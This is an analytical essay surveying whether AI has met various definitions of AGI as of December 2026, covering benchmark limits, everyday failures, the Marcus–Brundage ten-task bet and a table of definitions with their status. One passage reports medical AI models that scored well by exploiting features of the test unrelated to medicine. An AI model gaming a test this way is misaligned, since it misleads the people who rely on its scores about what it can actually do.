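No benchmark draws its tasks from the full range of mental work, because designers need tasks that they can describe in a prompt and mark at a reasonable cost. If 30% of mental work never meets those conditions, an AI could pass 60 or 6,000 benchmark tasks and still be unable to do any of that 30%. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that rising scores don't show that AI has met the requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't cover them all.

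Success on one task may not carry over even to very similar tasks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research on medical AI in which models still answered accurately without information they should have needed, but became unreliable after minor changes to the questions. The models had evidently learned to use features of the test that were unrelated to medicine.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) agrees that audits of benchmarks undermine the inference from scores to general ability, but it goes much further and argues that AGI is impossible, because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. This second argument works only if a machine has to model such systems to do what people do. AI proved famous theorems without a mathematical model of a mathematician's brain, and it may not need one for other mental work either.

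### Failures at ordinary tasks

In early 2026 Todd listed things that AI did worse than almost any adult, including managing a contractor decorating a bathroom, flying a drone, running a vending machine when customers try to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. He concluded from these failures that AI was impressively general but not yet AGI.

Some of his examples are out of date. He wrote that the best models couldn't beat a *Pokémon* game for children, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. He also said they often failed at simple web navigation, which Astra handles much better. But AI still fails in similar ways. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself and that lost $62,000 in four months. New shops often lose money under human managers too, but the AI also made the basic mistakes of falling behind on the rent and approving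 requests for time off without considering them.

One could answer Todd with the point made in *Nature* that no individual can do everything. That is a good defence of a system that fails at specialist work, since a physicist who can't read Sanskrit is still generally intelligent, but it works poorly against Todd's examples. People's specialist skills differ, but his examples are ordinary abilities that nearly all adults share. A system that lacks some of these may be intelligent, but its abilities are not yet as broad as a person's.

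A reader on Leiter Reports raises a related complaint about fairness. The authors don't expect AI to match number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, because no human could do both. The reader replies that no human has read most of the internet either, and that if AI gets credit for breadth that comes from enormous resources, it should be expected to have depth too. By December 2026, AI had done much to answer this complaint, at least in mathematics and physics calculations.

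Chilson and Schwitzgebel think both sides conclude too much from individual results. An odd failure doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, because every intelligent system has blind spots. People can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation, but dolphins would be wrong to conclude from this that we are stupid. An excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, also doesn't show ability at anything else. IQ scores may correlate with other abilities in people, but that correlation may not hold for other intelligent systems.

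Their view helps clarify the word "intelligence" but doesn't refute Todd's conclusion. A threshold that compares AI with people has to include the tasks people can do, even if those tasks would seem arbitrary to another species. How much failing at one ordinary task matters then depends on whether the threshold requires every task, as Legg's minimal AGI does, or only most of them.

### Ten tasks from Marcus and Brundage

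The AGI Society responded to the September claims by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. It found no generally accepted test. Some older proposals, such as Wozniak's coffee test, which requires making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, need a robot. For Turing's imitation game, the comparison relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Using that evidence is reasonable if Astra is at least as good at conversation as they were, but it doesn't test Astra directly.

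Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made one of the newer proposals when they chose ten very different tasks for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred to these tasks when he responded to Huang.

Seven of them don't call for prize-winning work:

- follow a new film well enough to explain its plot and characters
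- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer, write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and make a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. An AI that did everything else would score only seven, so it would need at least one of these to reach eight. So the threshold is higher than the film and biography tasks suggest, and most people would never meet it.

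AI has made the most obvious progress on the mathematical task, as OpenAI showed by translating its Navier–Stokes paper into Lean. ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging evidence for the video game task. The Navier–Stokes solution itself might count as the great discovery, if the judges allow mathematics. AI could then reach eight tasks without writing a good novel, but it would still need to do all seven other tasks, several of which require it to succeed every time.

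### Which definitions has AI met?

Huxiu argues that the dispute should have ended if AI had really crossed the threshold, so the continuing disagreement shows that it hasn't. This doesn't follow, because people who use different definitions can go on disagreeing whatever AI does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to contested ideas in politics and art, which competent people apply differently because they value different things. More evidence about AI may not settle such a dispute.

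That paper also used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. It did not hold under definitions based on psychological tests, learning efficiency or DeepMind's levels, and the result under the economic definition was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, so another scorer might have reached different verdicts.

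The loosest definition requires only generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. The first large language models were barely articulate but already general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. By his definition, AGI arrived years ago. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term, disagrees. He finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

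The evidence most relevant to the definition in OpenAI's charter is missing. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work. The charter also requires high autonomy. Huxiu reports that Astra can handle tasks of up to 12 hours alone at a 50% success rate, but only up to 70 minutes at 80%.

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Untested" means that nobody has published a test that covers the whole definition.

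| Definition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generality at any level (Agüera y Arcas) | Met | Language models accept an open-ended range of requests |
| General intelligence (Chen and colleagues) | Met by the authors' standard | Fluent conversation and expert-level results in several fields; Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the standard |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | Their 2025 update rated AI one level lower; no comparison with skilled adults covers most cognitive tasks |
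| Expert AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Untested, probably unmet | The same gap in testing, with a higher standard |
| A score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unmet when last tested | GPT-5 scored 57; by August 2026 the authors had listed no scores for newer models |
| OpenAI's charter | Untested, probably unmet | Astra did well on some professional tasks, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work it tried to hand over |
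| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Probably unmet | Perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with preserved reasoning, but leading models did not improve over 30 rounds of one board game |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Untested as a set | Strong results in translating proofs; no clear success with a prize-level book or screenplay |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Unmet | Failures at ordinary tasks; in November Legg still placed it in the future |
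| Full AGI (Legg) | Unmet | It requires everything that minimal AGI does, and more |
| HLMI and FAOL | Unmet | Both include physical work that robots cannot yet do |
| Automated Coder | Unmet | In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast and that this threshold would need a factor of 20 |
| Superhuman and Superintelligent AI Researcher | Unmet | In August, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision |
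| TED-AI and ASI | Unmet | AI still falls below ordinary professional standards in some office work |
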